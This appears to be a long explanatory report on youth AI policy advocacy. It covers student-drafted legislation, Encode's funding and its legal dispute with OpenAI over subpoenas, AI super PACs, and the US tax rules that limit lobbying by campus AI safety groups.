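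Students brought their own proposals, which staff at the Kennedy Institute combined into a first draft. The students divided into subcommittees, amended the text and passed it by 82 votes to 16, according to AASA's *Students from All 50 States Produce National Framework for AI* (2026). MIT RAISE reports a vote of 84 to 14 and says more than 50 students made speeches.

The result, the STUDENTS FIRST Act, is stricter than adults might expect from teenagers. No student could use AI to write an assignment or make art for one. From ninth grade, when high school usually starts, students could use it for brainstorming, studying and editing, but only if the teacher allowed it. Teachers could ask students to defend their work aloud, so teachers would rely less on unreliable AI-detection software. A student accused of cheating could appeal, and school officials would have to investigate instead of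 trusting the software.

The act would also ban students from using deepfakes to bully or falsely accuse anyone at school. AI could not replace counsellors for students who need help with their mental health, and students and teachers could decline to use AI.

According to AASA's *The Students First Act* (2026), Zora Nobel, who represented Maine, told the other students that the text contained repetition and "at times, contradictions". One clause would require companies to address "all known biases" in their products but does not explain what would count as addressing them. Marissa Donjuan, a student from Colorado, told Langreo that the students had not considered who would pay for the training they wanted.

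Two students came to the event from each state, according to MIT News's summary of a *Boston Globe* column, so the states had equal weight regardless of population. AASA's announcement does not explain how the hosts chose the students. At least one was already active in school politics, since Donjuan is the student representative on her school board.

The act has no legal force, but it has had a small practical effect. A science teacher in Florida told Langreo that he had added oral exams to his AI policy after seeing the students' version. A superintendent in Georgia planned to use the act to write her district's first policy, though she doubted that teachers needed a state course every two years. Few campaigns by youth groups have such a clear link between a proposal and a change, though this change has so far affected only one teacher's classes.

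In both Boston and Canada, participants proposed tighter limits for people younger than themselves. The Boston high-school students would allow supervised AI use only from ninth grade onward. The Canadians, most of them legally adults, supported age checks that would mainly restrict children. The participants may have been right, since they had seen the harm themselves, but the younger people they wanted to restrict did not take part.

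### A declaration in one afternoon

More than 600 young people attended a larger event that the United Nations hosted in New York on 12 August 2026. UN (2026) reports that delegates presented a Youth-led Declaration on AI Policy and Governance after discussions and workshops.

The UN programme scheduled a session for participants' input at 16:15 and the presentation of the finished document at 17:30. Few of the 600 participants can have influenced its wording much in that time, unless they had contributed beforehand. The Canadian forums had about 25 people each, so every participant had far more opportunity to change the text.

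### Chatbots come before catastrophe

Children's safety and deepfakes come up in almost all of this work, while catastrophic risk is a priority mainly for Encode and for the group in Gold's report.

| Subject | Who has taken it up | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children's safety | Young People's Alliance, Design It For Us, Gen(Z)AI | Restrictions on chatbots, safer design, less flattery |
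| Deepfakes | Encode, the group in Gold's report, Gen(Z)AI, the student senators | Removal of fakes, rights over one's likeness, bans on harassment |
| Use in schools | The student senators | Lessons about AI, limits on its use, appeals |
| Jobs | Encode in 2024 | Retraining, possibly a basic income |
| Catastrophic risk | Encode, the group in Gold's report | Safety rules for the most capable models |

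Encode has moved away from the other youth groups. In 2024, Billen told Quach that deepfakes and disinformation were young people's most immediate concerns, because anyone active on social media came across them. He also mentioned broader worries about work, school and autonomous weapons.

Jobs get surprisingly little attention, given how many young people will soon be looking for one. JURIST's *UN youth advocates convene to discuss AI policies* cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the categories most exposed to AI. None of the 17 Canadian recommendations deals with employment. The organisers may not have included it as a topic, or perhaps nobody has found a jobs policy as simple to campaign for as a ban on deepfakes.

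### What surveys reveal about young people

Recent surveys support the focus on online safety. In 2025 the child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17. About one in four reported some form of online sexual interaction, according to Thorn's *AI, emerging harms, and online safety* (2026). Some described exploring with people they trusted, and others pressure or threats.

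Estimates of how many teenagers turn to AI for company depend heavily on the survey question. *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 12% of US teenagers said they used chatbots for advice or emotional support, and estimates that this amounts to roughly three million people. Common Sense Media reports that more than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions. The second figure is more useful to advocates who want to show a crisis, but both can be correct, because someone may chat with an AI character for fun without asking it for help.

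These figures show what young people do, but not which laws they want. Someone who relies on a chatbot might want stricter rules for it or might strongly object to losing it. As with the polls on SB 1047, a fair question would have to mention a policy's drawbacks, such as every chatbot user having to prove their age. A poll could also ask people to rank jobs, deepfakes, chatbots and catastrophic risk, since a group with limited time has to prioritise among them too.

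### Can anyone speak for a generation?

Young people's views on AI seem varied enough to support Revanur's doubt that anyone can claim to be the public's voice. The Halifax forum recommended age checks for generative AI, but most of the young people Fischer and colleagues spoke to thought bans alone would not work, because many teenagers would get around them and use less safe products. In ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy*, its teen advisers joined councils from other countries in warning against relying only on restrictions.

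Even the meaning of "young" varies widely. Thorn surveyed nine-year-olds, while Design It For Us has leaders as old as 26. Someone who is 26 in 2026 had already left school when ChatGPT came out, so they have no more personal experience of doing homework with a chatbot available than an older adult does.

"Youth-led" describes who makes a group's decisions, and a group like Encode can usefully argue for an audit requirement without a mandate from young people. The label is misleading when a group uses it to suggest that its whole generation agrees. Zamaan Qureshi, a co-chair of Design It For Us, complained in MediaPost about parents and executives who claim to know what is best for young people. Thirteen-year-olds could reasonably make the same complaint about a 24-year-old who claims to speak for them.

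### The case for youth seats

Others have developed the argument for youth seats since the ten youth groups' 2023 letter. Fischer and colleagues, one of them a high-school student, want governments to set up teen advisory councils and invite more young people to testify. They say young people should take part in policymaking from choosing priorities to evaluating finished policies.

Their strongest examples concern mistakes adults would not notice. A New York bill would require companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI. Many teenagers told the researchers such notices are easy to ignore, and suggested that chatbots instead encourage users to see friends or do something offline. Some also said AI could help when they could not reach a psychologist or were ashamed to see one. A ban would remove that help, so lawmakers would need to consider what should replace it.

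This evidence comes from interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers, which is enough to discover a problem but not to measure how common it is. Harrison also has a personal interest, since she founded one of the three youth coalitions that the article recommends to policymakers. But the argument does not depend on young people agreeing, because a single teenager can point out that everyone clicks past a warning, and officials can then test the claim.

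Seats are less suited to deciding between values, such as privacy and protection, because two or three members cannot represent millions of people, and officials may choose the most confident or agreeable applicants. Participants in Gen(Z)AI complained that governments usually asked for young people's opinions only after making the main decisions.

Fischer and colleagues recommend paying members and including a wide range of ages and backgrounds. Governments could go further by choosing members by lot, as the Canadian organisers did, and by showing them drafts that can still be changed. A statement published by Social Tech Trust likewise says that young people's feedback to companies "must be able to change the final design". An advisory council could show that it met this standard by publishing its advice next to each draft, along with the official reasons for accepting or rejecting that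 advice.

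## Who pays for Encode, and how have AI companies and critics responded to it?

Foundations and individual donors fund Encode, including two funders known for their concern about catastrophic risk. In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to demand a full list of Encode's donors and all its documents on SB 53, and Encode refused. Relations have since improved, and in 2026 OpenAI supported the Illinois audit law that Encode also backed.

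### Encode's donors

Encode names seven funders on its website. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the We Are Family Foundation and America's Promise Alliance mainly support young people. The Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan Markle set up, and the Heising-Simons Foundation, a family foundation in California, have broader interests. The other two, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, focus on catastrophic risk.

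The list is a selection and names no individual donors. A shorter version on the same page names three funders and "others", leaving out both funders that focus on catastrophic risk.

Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. The rule does not mention investors in those companies, and one such investor, Jaan Tallinn, finances one of Encode's funders. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and in 2021 led the first large funding round for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In 2025 twelve evaluators advised him on which groups to fund, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Profit is an unlikely motive, because he was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed.

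Encode does not publish the size of each gift, and only scattered information about its budget is available. An old ActBlue page for donations to Encode Justice names Future Incubator as the fundraiser, so the student network seems to have relied on another organisation to collect money. By March 2025 Encode had its own corporation, Encode AI Corporation, which registered to lobby Congress. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* reports $90,000 of federal lobbying across three filings and the use of an outside firm, TheGroup DC. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists $50,000 and $170,000 for Encode as estimates of how much more funding it could use, not as grants.

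Staff growth is a better sign of how the budget has changed. Encode had three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*) and ten people by the second half of 2026. Its costs must have risen sharply, but it does not appear to have said which donors paid for the expansion.

### Why Encode sided with Musk

Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. It later created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to hand control to a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Musk was already suing OpenAI and had asked a federal judge in Oakland to stop the restructuring.

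On 27 December Encode asked to file an amicus brief in support of that one request. Musk's side consented, while OpenAI and Microsoft did not. In Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), its lawyers argued that the change would release OpenAI from promises it had made as a charity:

- **Duty to the public.** The nonprofit's board had a legal duty to pursue safe AI that benefits humanity. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public no such duty.
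- **Help for a rival.** OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Encode doubted that a company seeking returns for investors could legally do this.
- **Emergency powers.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in 2022 that the existing structure let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". The board would lose that power.

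Encode concluded that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Encode (2024) announced the brief with supportive statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Hinton pointed out that OpenAI had received tax benefits as a nonprofit and said that letting it drop its promises when they became inconvenient would set a bad example.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the brief but refused to block the restructuring. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she considered it a "toss-up" whether anyone had created a charitable trust, but thought the public interest at stake probably justified an early trial on that question. Encode's brief addressed the public interest, but so did the case as a whole, and the court had also accepted a brief from Delaware's attorney general. Gonzalez Rogers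 later rejected a brief from former OpenAI employees. The post *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* suggests that timing may explain the difference, since Encode filed before she ruled on the injunction.

Encode also co-led a public campaign called Not For Private Gain, which tried to keep the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI and to get more money for the OpenAI Foundation.

### A subpoena at dinner

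In April, OpenAI (2025) responded to Musk's lawsuit with counterclaims accusing him of harassing the company. These gave it a legal reason to seek evidence from outsiders about what Musk had done. In August, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at home with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI sent another subpoena to Encode's corporate address.

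The full list of nine requests appears in a post by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*. Five of them concerned possible links with Musk, such as donations, a role in founding Encode or help with an open letter to OpenAI. Two of those five also covered contacts with Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Another concerned attempts to buy OpenAI, including a bid in February 2025. The remaining three went much further, asking for:

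- the name of every Encode funder, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure
- all documents and communications about SB 53, including any that involved Musk.

Legislators and lobbyists were still negotiating SB 53 at the time. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode's staff worried that OpenAI would read their texts and that their conversations with legislators would leak. Some of those messages might also have identified OpenAI employees who had spoken to Encode in confidence. Encode objected and handed over nothing. Calvin says OpenAI never replied to the objection.

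The *San Francisco Standard* reported on the subpoena in September, but Calvin kept quiet about the request on SB 53 until Newsom had signed the bill. Goldman quotes him as saying he did not want the story to be about "Encode and OpenAI fighting". In a thread on X on 10 October, which received about six million views, Calvin accused OpenAI of using its dispute with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there.

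Calvin also described a letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom's office to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. He thought this could have exempted the largest developers from the main requirements of SB 53.

### OpenAI's answer

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He wrote that Encode was among the first outside groups to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a commercial rival was working with Encode. He said that subpoenas were routine and that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. In a later post, he said lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents, then negotiate a narrower set. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to align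 it with other standards.

Kwon's statement about SB 53 may be literally true. Revanur accepts that OpenAI had stopped formally opposing the bill by then, but says the company was still lobbying against it in Sacramento. A request to count other agreements as compliance could fit either Kwon's account or Revanur's.

His reasons explain some of the requests better than others. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court and could fairly ask whether he was paying his supporters, but the lawsuit does not explain why it needed every document about a California bill. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, called it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit over an amicus brief. He also said that three other subpoenaed groups, the Midas Project, Eko and LASST, had not filed briefs in Musk's case. All three had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had worked on the Not For Private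 Gain letter, so he was not a neutral observer, but OpenAI could have used the court record to disprove his claim about the briefs if it was false.

Page was less convincing when he wrote that OpenAI could have learned who funded Encode's effort by reading the brief. Encode had told the court that nobody except itself and its lawyers paid for the brief, which does not show who funds Encode.

The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would explain the breadth of the demands without any plan to intimidate. But Kwon defended the requests after seeing the objections, so by then the company's leaders had endorsed the approach. Lee had covered similar cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this, though Richard Ngo, who created the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, thought Lee's phrase "scorched-earth"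 was extremely hyperbolic.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that speaking up might put his career at risk. He urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

Kwon announced that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side collects evidence, had closed. OpenAI never got the documents, but Encode had spent time and legal effort on the dispute in the last weeks of its campaign for SB 53.

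### The restructuring goes ahead

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It completed a revised restructuring in October. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company and does not have to give away a minimum share of its assets each year. The subpoenas are among the reasons other nonprofits distrust the foundation.

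Encode lists this among its recent wins and claims to have "improved the outcome". That modest wording is appropriate, since the final arrangement falls well short of what Encode's brief demanded. It is hard to say how much Encode contributed to the improvement. The two attorneys general could threaten to block the deal, which no campaign group could do, and Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI. Public criticism may have encouraged the attorneys general to ask for more. Their offices' notes or correspondence could show whether the arguments in the Not For Private Gain letter influenced their terms.

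### A softer statement

Encode later published a much friendlier statement about OpenAI. An 80,000 Hours interviewer quoted passages from it to Revanur, which said that it was "reasonable for OpenAI to have concerns about collusion", that OpenAI wanted to be a force for good, and that people criticised the company disproportionately. The interviewer thought Encode sounded intimidated.

Revanur replied that she had wanted the public to know about the incident without ruling out later work with OpenAI, whose lobbyists Encode meets in every state where it supports a bill. She pointed out that the statement had also said OpenAI's conduct was well below the standard it should hold itself to, and she felt the company's support for the Illinois bill had since vindicated her.

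The interviewer also quoted a remark that OpenAI's success was "critical to American dominance", but this was not a concession, because Encode had already said in its December 2024 press release that it championed American dominance in AI. Admitting that the suspicion of collusion was reasonable was a bigger step, since Calvin had called the same suspicion a pretext. The admission may have been a sensible trade for better access, but it also shows how a group that needs a company's cooperation can find it harder to criticise that company in public.

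### Whose agenda is it?

OpenAI mainly suspected that business rivals were using Encode. One of its lawyers, Ann O'Leary, said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI offered little evidence that rivals were involved. Its best lead was probably the Future of Life Institute, which funds Encode and received $10 million from Musk in 2015. But a ten-year-old gift to one of several funders only weakly connects Musk to Encode, and the institute has had much larger donors since.

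A more plausible criticism is that donors who worry about catastrophic risk can make their own priorities look like those of a youth movement, even without secret funding or a business motive. Encode's agenda did narrow towards catastrophic risk, and two of its named funders share that concern. In its brief, Encode said it was "uniquely qualified" to represent the public interest because it represented "a movement of young people", citing more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. It did not mention asking those volunteers for their views when it explained its interest in the case. The polls it cited as evidence of public concern covered American adults or voters in general.

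Calvin answered that OpenAI seemed unable to believe in "an organization of people who just, like, actually care about this". Revanur says ChatGPT changed her mind about catastrophic risk. Encode also has donors with other interests, and still works on deepfakes and children's safety.

The dates and amounts of the grants would help settle the matter. If the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund first gave money after Encode changed direction, they were probably choosing a group that already agreed with them. Even then, they could have influenced it by paying for some parts of its work and not others. Encode could publish this information voluntarily, which would put it in a better position to ask AI companies for transparency.

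The charge of posing as a mass movement is weaker now than in 2024, because Encode no longer presents itself as one.

Some of Encode's defenders have ties to the same donors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the thezvi blog and called OpenAI's behaviour paranoid, was an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. The text of the subpoena is still good evidence, since Kwon published it himself.

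### Leading the Future

AI industry figures who oppose regulation have far more money than Encode. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, helped found it.

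The super PAC's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in 2026. It spent $8.2 million against him, about 90 times the $90,000 in federal lobbying that Encode reported in its three filings. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Leading the Future was in trouble by mid-October 2026. It had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested, and a spokesman for Conway said he regretted giving. The group and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and had over $20 million left. Together, these sums are well below the $125 million that Revanur's interviewer said it had raised, perhaps because some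 donors had only made pledges or the group had other costs.

Super PACs that favour safety rules were meanwhile raising more. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending, and Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. AI companies and their employees now fund both sides, so the contest is no longer simply between rich companies and small nonprofits.

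Revanur had predicted some of this, arguing that money wins elections when voters are not paying attention, as with cryptocurrency, where about 90% of the candidates backed by a similar super PAC, Fairshake, won in 2024. She said AI was becoming too prominent for the same method to work, and that the industry's super PACs looked more and more like "a paper tiger". She said this before Bores lost. His defeat suggests that such spending can still threaten an individual politician, although he may have lost for other reasons. Other legislators may hesitate to sponsor a bill like his.

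### Why did OpenAI support audits in Illinois?

Revanur thought OpenAI had changed its position on audits partly because many of its employees had only recently noticed what its global affairs team was doing. She also thought that attacking politicians like Bores was not working, and that the company had become more willing to listen to Encode and similar groups because they had tried to be good-faith critics.

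Some independent evidence supports the role of employees. Achiam publicly criticised the subpoenas, and staff protests later made Brockman withdraw his donation. The donation was a separate decision, made after the Illinois bill passed, but its withdrawal shows that employees could change what a senior executive did. The evidence for Encode's own influence is weaker.

OpenAI may also have had a simpler commercial reason. Lehane had said after SB 53 passed that the company wanted a single federal approach instead of differing state laws. Once California and New York had similar laws, a third on the same template would add little to OpenAI's costs apart from the audits, and supporting it could win goodwill for the negotiations in Congress. This explanation would be less likely if OpenAI also backed compulsory audits in a federal bill that left state laws alone, because the company would be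 accepting stricter rules without getting a single standard in return.

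## Should campus groups teach AI policy or campaign for it?

A teacher should present opposing views fairly and let students choose between them, while a campaigner needs members to back one position and act on it. Most campus groups have good reasons to put teaching first. US tax law allows them some campaigning, but their funders may not allow any.

### Where teaching turns into persuasion

The conflict between teaching and campaigning often starts with the syllabus. Khire and colleagues are changing Georgia Tech's fellowship to spend more time on strategy and on "motivating AI safety", and less on technical papers. They also want more speakers who explain why the subject matters, because audiences struggled to follow talks on narrow research. Beginners probably learn more this way. But the organisers of a course meant to motivate people want them to reach a particular conclusion, and may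 be tempted to leave out good critics.

Choosing speakers raises a similar problem. The founder of the AI policy group at George Washington University wanted it to soon follow any Democratic speaker with a Republican one. This rule balances the parties, but a group could obey it and still invite only people who agree about the risks of AI.

Recruitment is harder to balance because much of it happens in private. Yixiong Hao, co-director of the Georgia Tech group, told the university's news service in April 2026 that one student could do little directly in the next three to five years and could have more influence by "convincing smart people" to work on AI safety. The group's leaders hold about four individual meetings a week with newcomers because they believe blogs and talks alone won't persuade people to change careers. These meetings can be generous mentoring, but they also let an older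 student try to change a younger one's plans with nobody present to argue the other side.

Organisers can also persuade people by leaving topics out. A member of Carnegie Mellon's group, who blogs as edwardf8, writes that the group rarely discusses AI's short-term threats, probably because people at the university are less inclined to talk about them. The member heard them discussed properly only at a workshop elsewhere.

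When a campus group makes a public statement, it also commits members who never agreed to it. After the Harvard and MIT groups supported SB 1047 in 2024, any member who opposed the bill belonged to an organisation that backed it. The Georgia Tech group's talk against publishing the weights of frontier models committed its members less, because listeners could attribute the argument to the speakers.

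A campaign also needs people to phone legislators, and a list of past fellows is a good place to find them, but those students gave their addresses to join a reading group. A charity may sell or rent its mailing list to political campaigns. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) lists signs that such a deal is unbiased: the charity does this regularly, charges its usual rate and offers the list to every candidate. A club that gave its list to one friendly candidate would show none of these signs. Sharing the list with a group that lobbies on bills is less risky legally, but students could feel just as misled, so organisers should ask them first.

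### What tax law allows

Three kinds of US nonprofit matter here. Public charities and private foundations both come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and social welfare organisations come under section 501(c)(4). Public charities draw money from many sources, while private foundations draw it from only a few.

| Type | Lobbying | Backing candidates | Tax deduction for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
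| Public charity | Limited | Never | Yes |
| Private foundation | Usually taxed at 20% of the amount spent | Never | Yes |
| Social welfare organisation | Unlimited | Yes, if this is not its main activity | Generally no |

A charity can measure its lobbying in two ways. Under the default test, which sets no fixed limit, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities. Courts consider how important lobbying is to the charity's purpose, how much time it takes and whether it is continuous. According to Chung, they have accepted lobbying that took between 5% and 20% of a charity's spending.

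The alternative is a spending test, which a charity chooses by filing a one-page form. *Measuring lobbying activity*, a guide from the IRS, the federal tax agency, gives the limit as 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million can use $250,000 for lobbying. It can spend up to a quarter of that limit, or $62,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means asking the general public to contact legislators. Political Law Briefing (2026) confirms that this cap still applies.

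A charity that goes over the limit pays a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its exemption only if it normally spends more than one and a half times the limit, which the IRS usually judges over four years. The spending test is clearer and often more generous than the default, but Chung cites a 2012 estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen it.

Much policy work does not count as lobbying. The IRS defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, which includes bills, local ordinances and ballot measures but not the decisions of executive agencies. Georgia Tech's comments on the White House's AI plans would not normally count, but the Harvard and MIT groups' support for SB 1047 would have counted if a charity had given it. Testimony does not count if a legislature has formally asked for it.

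US tax law lets an educational charity argue for a position if it gives "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for people to form their own opinions, according to the regulation that the IRS quotes. A good teacher would go further, because a course could set out the facts about a pause in AI development accurately and still leave opponents of a pause only ten minutes at the end.

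The rules on elections are much stricter. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes an absolute ban on charities supporting or opposing candidates, although they may hold non-partisan forums and register voters. For example, a charity-run group in California could have had Scott Wiener explain SB 53 in 2026, while he was running for Congress, if it had invited and announced him as the law's author and kept the election and any fundraising out of the event. If he had come as a candidate, the group should have given his opponents an equal opportunity to speak.

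### What universities add

A student club is usually not itself a charity, but most universities are charities or public bodies and do not want a club to speak for them. In 1972 the IRS ruled that a university was not lobbying or campaigning when it supported a student newspaper that printed students' political opinions. A club's statements are likewise its own, as long as they do not appear to come from the university.

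Universities also set their own rules on registration, rooms, posters and the use of their names. The George Washington founder avoided much of this paperwork by working inside an existing society. The Supreme Court held in *Healy v. James* (1972) that a public college could not refuse to recognise a student group just because it disliked the group's views. The ruling protects groups at public universities such as Georgia Tech and Berkeley. Private universities such as MIT and George Washington have more freedom to set conditions, so organisers there need to check their university's rules before they campaign.

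### May a group ask its members to call a senator?

Suppose a campus group gets its money through a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. The group's president wants to email members asking them to call their senator in support of the MONITOR Act, Adam Schiff's bill to license frontier models.

The email would be lobbying because it takes a view on a specific bill and asks people to contact a legislator. It would still be lobbying if it left out the request but printed the senator's phone number, because under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) printing the number counts as encouragement to call.

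Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021) explains that an email asking members to contact legislators counts as direct lobbying, so it does not use up the smaller allowance for grassroots lobbying. A member is someone who has given more than a nominal amount of time or money. An organiser who works five hours a week should qualify, but someone who only left an address at the club fair does not. Fellows on an eight-week course are harder to classify because they mostly receive teaching. The regulation also refers to members of the charity, so the sponsor would need to check whether the club's members count as its own.

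Suppose the email goes to 60 members and 40 people from the club fair, and the sponsor pays someone $200 to write and send it. Because more than half the recipients are members, the sponsor can count $120 as direct lobbying and $80 as grassroots lobbying. If the email also asks members to get their friends to call, all $200 counts as grassroots. These amounts are small, but the sponsor's other projects share the same allowance. A volunteer's time doesn't count under the spending test, but it could matter under the default test, because courts look at time as well as money.

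Tax law would probably allow the email, but the grant agreement might not. In early 2025, groups funded by Open Philanthropy could not do any political or lobbying work. Kairos took over that funding in the summer, so groups need to check their current terms. Foundations have reason to be careful because they usually pay tax on their own lobbying.

A group that cannot lobby can still tell its members what a bill would do and what it thinks of the bill, without asking anyone to act. Under the spending test, this is not lobbying if the message goes only to members and the bill directly concerns both them and the organisation. Members can then decide for themselves whether to call their legislators.

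That version also puts less pressure on students. At Georgia Tech, the fellowship's organisers also recommend people for workshops and jobs. A first-year student who wants a recommendation may find it hard to ignore a request to call a senator, even if nobody checks whether they called.

### The case for teaching first

The group at George Washington University promotes no policy agenda. Its founder wanted members to form and argue for their own opinions, and would have welcomed a student who disagreed with everything the AI safety community had published. The founder was not confident in any set of policies, and suspected that a pause in AI development would do more harm than good.

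Uncertainty about which law would help is a strong argument for teaching, because organisers who are unsure can do more good by preparing people who may work it out than by collecting support for a guess. The argument is weaker for a group whose members have studied a bill closely and agree about it.

A teaching group can also survive disagreement more easily. If half the members think SB 53 is a mistake, a discussion of the law improves, while a campaign for it might collapse. Students who want to work for either party, or for a federal agency, may prefer to keep their names off a club's political statements, although some employers would value campaign experience.

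Teaching probably helps a campus group gain access to both parties. The group belonged to a society that promotes American leadership abroad, and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, paid for a dinner with students after its scholar's lecture. A club known for demanding strict regulation might have had more trouble attracting such partners. But campaigners can work with conservatives too, as Encode does with those who want to protect families.

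The founder's main regret was that many members never understood the arguments about catastrophic risk. Most of their memos covered subjects the founder called "mundane", such as deepfakes, mental-health chatbots and using AI for economic growth. The founder did not need members to agree about superintelligence, but thought nobody could be well informed about AI policy without understanding why some people worry about it.

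The group could fill this gap in the course without taking up a cause. A fair syllabus can include the best case for and against worrying about extinction. But the founder's judgement that other subjects were irrelevant is disputed. Youth groups and teenagers themselves rank chatbots and deepfakes among their main concerns. If organisers focus on superintelligence because they think students ought to care about it most, they have taken a step towards campaigning.

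The group accepted people with milder worries partly because its founder hoped some would come to care about existential risk as they learned more. A teacher can reasonably hope to persuade students, but the students should be able to find out about that hope.

### Short timelines and the case for campaigning

The case for campaigning depends largely on how soon AI advances. Many organisers expect AI to match human experts well before a new graduate could build a career in government. If they are right, a student who helps to pass a law this year could have more influence than one who becomes a senior official in 2036.

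Georgia Tech's organisers planned in 2025 to "expand advocacy efforts". The organisers Yixiong and Parv expected AI to become a major issue for voters, especially because of privacy, misuse and unemployment. They wanted to run workshops with BlueDot Impact and the AI Safety Awareness Foundation to explain advanced AI to politicians, local business leaders and community leaders, but had not settled the details. They also planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, who would need at least two years to become useful in industry. They thought calling themselves a college club had limited their ambitions.

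Most of this advocacy would have consisted of teaching people in power about AI. A workshop for a mayor on what AI can do is not lobbying unless it supports a particular piece of legislation. Fairness would have been a bigger concern than legal limits, because a mayor with one free afternoon is unlikely to hear from critics separately.

Other organisers were having the same debate when they met in January 2025 at OASIS 4.0, a three-day workshop in Berkeley. Advice based on their discussions circulated afterwards and placed great weight on short AI timelines. At the time, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would be able to do almost all fully remote jobs by the end of 2027. The advice recommended concentrating on people who could make a difference within two or three years, and investing more in governance because newcomers have less existing research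 to catch up on than in most fields.

Yet the same advice was cautious about campaigning, warning that because most universities lean left, successful campus activism could make AI safety look like a left-wing cause and put off the conservative lawmakers whose votes it needs. It suggested writing opinion pieces and open letters, and contacting Kairos before doing anything that might damage the field's credibility. Protests might make sense, it said, after a severe AI disaster or as part of a national protest led by a respected organisation, but organisers should have clear policy aims and stay non-violent. It also gave future advocacy as one reason to keep a group going, so a group could teach now and still have members ready to campaign later.

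In a reply to Yixiong and Parv, an organiser at the University of Chicago challenged the link between short timelines and strategy. Even someone who thinks AI will probably transform the world within three years should ask where a student group has most influence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that timelines are short, but the group could achieve three times as much if they are long. Work aimed at long timelines is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for work aimed at short ones. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that believing in short timelines does not settle the question. The organiser admitted to being biased, because they thought short timelines much less likely than most organisers did. They also noted that the students most serious about acting quickly tend to leave university, as three had done at Chicago.

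The wider AI safety movement is similarly divided over public campaigning. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a report by Social Change Lab, a protest research group, that found most AI safety advocacy slow and cut off from the public. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, argues that experts underestimate how well ordinary people can understand the subject. She points to Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

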